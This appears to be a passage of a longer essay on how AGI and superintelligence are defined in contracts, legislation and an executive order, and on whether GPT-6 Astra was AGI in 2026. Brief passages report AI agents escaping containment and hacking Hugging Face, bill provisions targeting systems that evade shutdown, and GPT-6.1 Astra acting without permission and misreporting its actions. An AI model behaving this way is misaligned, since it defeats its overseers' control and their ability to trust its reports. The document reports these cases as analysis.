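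On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would use. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to another Decoder article.

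A panel can reach a verdict without a precise definition of AGI, much as a jury decides whether a driver was careless. It would have given OpenAI and Microsoft an acceptance test, though neither could be sure of the result in advance. In OpenAI's description, the panel would act after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but had no stated power to intervene if OpenAI didn't declare a system that qualified. A premature claim was the more serious risk for Microsoft, because a verified declaration would end its share of OpenAI's revenue.

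OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on February 27, 2026, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). On April 27, OpenAI announced amended terms in a post that does not mention AGI (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the amended terms with those of October 2025.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
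| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which programmers use its models | Until AGI | OpenAI can serve all its products through any cloud provider |

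The new payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to use dates and a cap on payments, which an accountant can check, in place of a condition that experts would have had to interpret. The change supports the critics' claim that people cannot reliably recognise AGI without a definition, although the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. The change is not evidence that AGI cannot be built, since OpenAI kept developing more capable models. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, this no longer affected how long the company had to share its revenue with Microsoft.

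### Two wordings of a ban

Dates could replace AGI in the Microsoft agreement because the companies mainly needed to know when payments would stop, but legislators who want to ban a kind of machine have to describe it. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means a machine more capable than people at most intellectual tasks. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, applied the ban to systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow human governments, and to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

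Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes further, covering any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. They issued another press release when they introduced the bill on September 23. It defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and is reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

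Suppose testers divide human thinking into 100 domains and agree on which people to compare the machine with. The two wordings would then treat these imaginary systems differently:

| System | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | "Exceeds" across most domains |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people in 80 domains and does worse in 20 | Banned | Allowed |
| Exceeds people in 40 domains and does worse in 60 | Banned if 40 domains are a "broad range" | Allowed |
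| Exceeds people in 60 domains and does worse in 40 | Banned | Banned |

The first system is as good as a person at most things and better at none. Many people would call it AGI, but hardly anyone would call it superintelligence. As the summary describes it, the ban on superintelligence would therefore also cover AGI.

The summary might even cover a system that has been on sale for years. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A prosecutor who compared it with an unskilled person could argue that it "matches" human performance. The sponsors surely did not intend this, but neither their summary nor the later press release specifies which people to compare a system with, though the press release's "exceeds" excludes the tasks on which ChatGPT was only equal.

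News reports on the bill as introduced use the narrower wording. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban covers AI that "surpasses" people's mental abilities in most fields, as well as AI that could destroy humanity or take away its power. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its introduction, used "exceeds" in a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

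Without the summary's phrase about easy modification, a developer could keep a model legal by testing it with a poor harness, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another. But the phrase also makes a model's legal status depend on changes that nobody has made yet, and developers may disagree about which changes are easy.

A vague definition is a more serious problem in a criminal law than in a research paper. The Standard reports that people who recklessly violate certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, and a developer who can't tell which machines are illegal will find that risk hard to judge. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.

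The bill's second test is whether a system could disempower humanity. This doesn't require a comparison with people, but nobody can safely run the test directly, so testers would have to infer the answer from the system's other abilities. According to the Hong Kong report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (HK01), the draft also bans systems that show certain precursors of superintelligence. These include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI.

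These provisions are easier to apply because they describe what must not happen, as Dalrymple and colleagues' safety specifications do. A tester can order a system to shut down and see whether it complies, although one trial cannot show that it always will. The provisions may also affect existing systems long before any machine exceeds people in most domains. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

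The House and Senate versions were both still in committee in November 2026. HK01 reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in that month's elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the party to take up the ban on the first day of the new Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the ban and could revise the definition when they do.

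### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, President Donald Trump adopted the word for all AI. In a September 22 speech to the United Nations, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that US government documents would use "super" instead. A week later, The White House (2026) published Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*.

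The order changes the name but keeps the statutory definition of AI, and a proposal for a new definition is due in late November. Trump's earlier order of January 2025, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, refers to the same provision, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Broadly, that provision defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set.

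An email spam filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages are unwanted. It therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" under the order, even though filtering email is all it does. The statutory definition is broad because it was written to cover a whole technology, and it does not specify how capable a system has to be.

The order and the bill would not contradict each other in court, since each applies its own definition. But people who hear that the government encourages "super intelligence" and that Congress may ban "superintelligence" might reasonably assume that both terms refer to the same machines.

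### Training compute as a legal threshold

The Sanders–Casar bill proposes a temporary pause on advanced AI that does not depend on defining intelligence. According to The Standard, the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

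Developers can estimate this number, known as training compute, before they start. For a language model the usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training algorithm works out how to improve it.

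GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which required roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and come under the pause. Inspectors could check a developer's figure against the capacity of its equipment. For example, 10,000 chips that each carry out 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

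Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. OpenAI had to test GPT-3 to find out what it could do, so a law that depended on abilities alone would often apply only after someone had built the system. A law intended to stop training needs a quantity known beforehand, such as training compute. The Microsoft agreement also used compute to address this problem. Under the October 2025 terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds.

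Training compute is only a proxy for ability, however. Kaplan and colleagues found that it predicts a language model's loss quite well, but it predicts particular abilities much less reliably. Training compute also leaves out improvements made after training. OpenAI's o3 raised its ARC score by using more compute to answer the questions, and Astra scored higher with one of the two harnesses than with the other, though the trained model was the same.

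Better methods can also produce the same ability with less training, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable systems. The bill tries to address this by having the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. Developers could still keep a model's training just below it, as Goodhart's law suggests. A threshold may also catch harmless systems, since a very large model that only forecasts the weather could use 10²⁵ operations.

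Legislators also disagree about the compute threshold. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets it at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Its definition of superintelligence refers to long-term autonomous operation. The published wordings of the Sanders–Casar definition don't mention autonomy, so their ban could cover a machine that only answers questions but does so better than people in most fields.

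The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a more limited way. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have capabilities that can pose systemic risks, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer can then present evidence that the model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Regulators can therefore act early on a number they can check and correct some misclassifications later, but those corrections still require evidence of what the model can do.

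## Judging the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to declaring that AGI had arrived. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he told journalists AGI's arrival "might be about this model" and closed the briefing by welcoming them to the AGI era. He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

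### What Brockman and Huang said

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI used to imagine AGI arriving at a point in time that everyone would agree on, and said that "it hasn't played out like that at all". According to Fortune (2026), he now thinks AGI has come in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

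He came closest to stating a threshold when he told Stratechery that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about public opinion, which a poll could check, but Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by polling people.

On September 6 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but he gave no argument for it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had said much the same in March. He named no definition in September, so readers can't tell what he thought had changed since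 then.

AGI Society found that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. The one challenge to this finding is The Next Web's report that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". The remarks quoted by Axios, Fortune and Siegler don't include the phrase, and even if he did use it, it would not help much as a definition. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the phrase means, smarter at what, and with which tools.

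OpenAI did apply a written threshold to one of Astra's abilities that week. It classed Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and neither step required it to decide whether Astra was AGI.

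### The AGI Society's report

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. Its list includes the imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's adjustable test, DeepMind's levels, ARC and the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Astra had direct results on only some of these. ARC Prize had tested it on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI reported scores on several other benchmarks:

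- 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems;
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of a computer;
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional work;
- 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business jobs that involve several programs.

AGI Society had only evidence from older GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

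Results from older models are a poor substitute for testing a newer one, even when the newer model is more capable. In Jones and Bergen's three-player trial, GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Astra might be less convincing as a human than GPT-4.5 was.

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with abilities that OpenAI has demonstrated only across several systems.

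### Ten tasks and a pass mark

One entry on the AGI Society's list comes from a bet. Gary Marcus, a scientist and a prominent sceptic of generative AI, made it in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters.
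2. Do much the same for new novels, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
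7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on the same terms.
10. Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide. Developers may adapt a system to each task for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

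This is close to an acceptance test, with a task list, a budget, a pass mark and judges. Three of the tasks require prize-level work, so a machine that did the other seven perfectly would still fail, as would nearly every human. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks describe superintelligence.

That is a fair objection to using the list as a definition of AGI, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A machine that achieves fewer than eight may still be general, particularly if it fails only at winning prizes.

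According to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, a brief news summary, Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria. Marcus is a party to the bet, so this is his own count and not the panel's. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task but don't satisfy it, because the task covers almost any video game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is also not enough for the tenth task, which requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

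### Six definitions applied to Astra

The table below applies six definitions from earlier sections to Astra. "Not tested" means testers know roughly what to do but have results only for other models. "Undecidable" means the definition leaves out something testers would need.

| Definition | Evidence needed | Evidence available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Interrogators mistake the machine for the human at least half the time | GPT-4.5 did this in short games when told to adopt a persona | Not tested |
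| Legg and Hutter's measure | A score over all computable environments, with an agreed reference machine and minimum score | A few games and benchmarks, with no agreed machine or minimum | Undecidable |
| Chollet's practical criterion | A thorough search that finds no task easy for ordinary people and hard for AI | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, but no agreed limit on the search | Undecidable |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance at a stated level on most cognitive tasks | ChatGPT reached the Emerging level in 2023, but higher levels lack an agreed list of tasks | Emerging AGI: met. Competent AGI: undecidable |
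| Ten-domain score | The level of a well-educated adult in all ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for memory storage | Not tested |
| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy, and better results than people at most economically valuable work | Mixed results on selected computer tasks | Not met |

Astra clearly meets only one definition of AGI, and ChatGPT had met that one three years earlier. Anyone who thinks AGI arrived in September 2026 in particular must be using a different definition.

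Chollet's criterion is one of the two hardest to apply because, without a limit on the search for counterexamples, only finding one can settle the question. If physical tasks count, making coffee is a counterexample, since Astra has no body. If only tasks on a screen count, ARC-AGI-3 is a possible source of counterexamples. It used to supply them, but whether it still does depends on which of Astra's two scores one accepts.

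Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't. His prediction directly addresses Chollet's criterion and may well be right, but it doesn't supply an example. ARC Prize's Mike Knoop wrote only that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

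The Charter is difficult to apply because the evidence points in different directions on its two main conditions. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is evidence that Astra outperforms humans at his kind of work only if "outperform" refers to speed.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of the company's economic-work benchmarks was missing from Astra's results. Astra ranked much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol had on GDPval-AA, a variant run by the ranking company Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Even a high rank would not have settled how Astra compared with professionals, because Infobae reports that by September the variant's scale used another AI model as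 its reference point instead of a human professional.

Autonomy is even harder to establish. Infobae cites METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 12-hour tasks half the time but could manage only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. An employer who wants to leave a machine unsupervised would care more about the second figure, and might want a success rate above 80%.

"Not met" is still a better verdict than "undecidable" for the Charter. Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench's business jobs, and it works only through a computer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. The Charter doesn't limit the comparison to computer work or to speed, though someone who applied both limits could reach a different verdict.

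### The case for yes

The best argument for yes came seven months before Astra, in a comment in Nature. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of the argument, and Erika Johnson summarises it for the University of California. In outline, it runs:

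1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. No individual human is perfect or good at everything, so a machine need not be either.
3. There is no exact threshold, but people recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
4. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, so they should judge machines in the same way.
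5. Language models converse adequately and solve expert problems in several fields, which is more than people demand of one another.
6. So language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and conversation, and the second covers olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems. The third covers revolutionary discoveries, which Chen and colleagues don't require because almost all people are incapable of them. They also answer several objections with comparisons. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, so a machine doesn't need to move to be intelligent. An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent, so a machine doesn't need its own goals. A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year, so slow learning doesn't count against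 a machine.

Astra strengthens the fifth step. Brockman emphasises that it can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Earlier systems usually needed a programmer to write a connector for each program, and many programs had no way to attach one. If Astra does this reliably, it can attempt a very large number of tasks that nobody prepared it for.

The fourth step is the weakest. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that it is reasonable to treat the same behaviour differently when we know that something else produced it. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they would look more closely if they knew that skilled people had been making imitations.

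GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination hardly any person would have. Expert results in several fields are therefore weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities than about a person's, and the tiers of evidence don't establish the "almost all" in the first step.

In another comment, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but in their replies call it a human-centred bias to require control of a body, even though controlling a body is one of the things humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

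The argument is more persuasive if it drops the first step and relies on the third. The range of questions that current language models can handle is much closer to a person's than to a calculator's. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, now a vice president at Google, takes roughly this position in Musser. He separates generality from performance, as DeepMind's levels do, and considers even the first large language models general, though barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago and Astra only raised its level of performance.

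### The case for no

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued more generally, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that such claims mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world, which has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

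Some of Astra's results fit this description. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its overall index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it had become worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. After the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's published rate of invented answers from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute such changes to "benchmaxxing", where a company reruns a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power until it finds the best score.

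These findings are a good reason to doubt that Astra reached some threshold that Sol had not. They are weaker evidence on whether either model is general, because a general machine can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks, just as people can become worse at things they used to do well.

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sets a different standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet and would learn from far less reading than a person does. Hardly anyone disputes how much text large language models need. Bach thinks this need disqualifies them as AGI, and it might also do so under Wang's or Chollet's definition, but Chen and colleagues think it is irrelevant.

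Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has reached AGI either, but her reason is that no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. This supports "undecidable" better than "no", because it would also prevent anyone from telling that Astra hasn't reached AGI.

### What Astra does and what the word means

Some disagreements over Astra are about its behaviour, and more testing can settle them without a definition of AGI. A complete and undisputed record of what Astra can do would show whether Marcus's count of one or two tasks out of ten is right, whether Walsh's condition for eating his hat has been met, how often Astra invents answers, and how much of a job it can finish unsupervised.

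Other disagreements would remain. Walsh could agree with Chen and colleagues on a list of trivial things that Astra gets wrong and still reach the opposite verdict. Walsh takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, whereas Chen and colleagues allow gaps because every person has some. Goertzel and Brockman might agree that Astra does a skilled person's work much faster but disagree about whether it lacks a creative spark that AGI requires. No test of Astra can show which of these meanings people should adopt.

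Infobae suggests that most speakers mean one of three things by "AGI": a machine that does well-defined tasks while a person watches, one that could be left to work alone like a trusted employee, or one that surpasses everyone. On this reading, Brockman meant the first and many of his critics were denying the second, so both sides could be right about Astra.

The dispute over the word also matters less for safety than it may seem. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument depends on how well people can supervise these models, so dropping the term AGI would not change its strength.

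### Later claims, to December 2026

On September 28 OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae reports that in tests the model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission and didn't always properly report what it had done. This shows that a more advanced model can be harder to leave unsupervised, but not that the original Astra had the same fault.

In October Demis Hassabis still placed AGI two or three years away, a shorter estimate than he had given before, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April he had listed what was missing, including the ability to keep learning from experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning. A team could test for each of these, but he would still have to say how much of each is enough.

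The most careful later claim came in November, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Fable 5.2. One Useful Thing defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, then tried the model on varied work. The model turned a small keyboard into a game console without public instructions, and planned a business after reading public agendas from 201 local governments. One Useful Thing called it "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. One person's trials cannot show how the model performs on most tasks, but the stated definition lets readers see which further trials would count for or against the verdict.

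OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before early December. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using a competitor's model. On December 1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. ETV Bharat's report on the speech, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), quotes no claim about AGI and no test of Altman's prediction.
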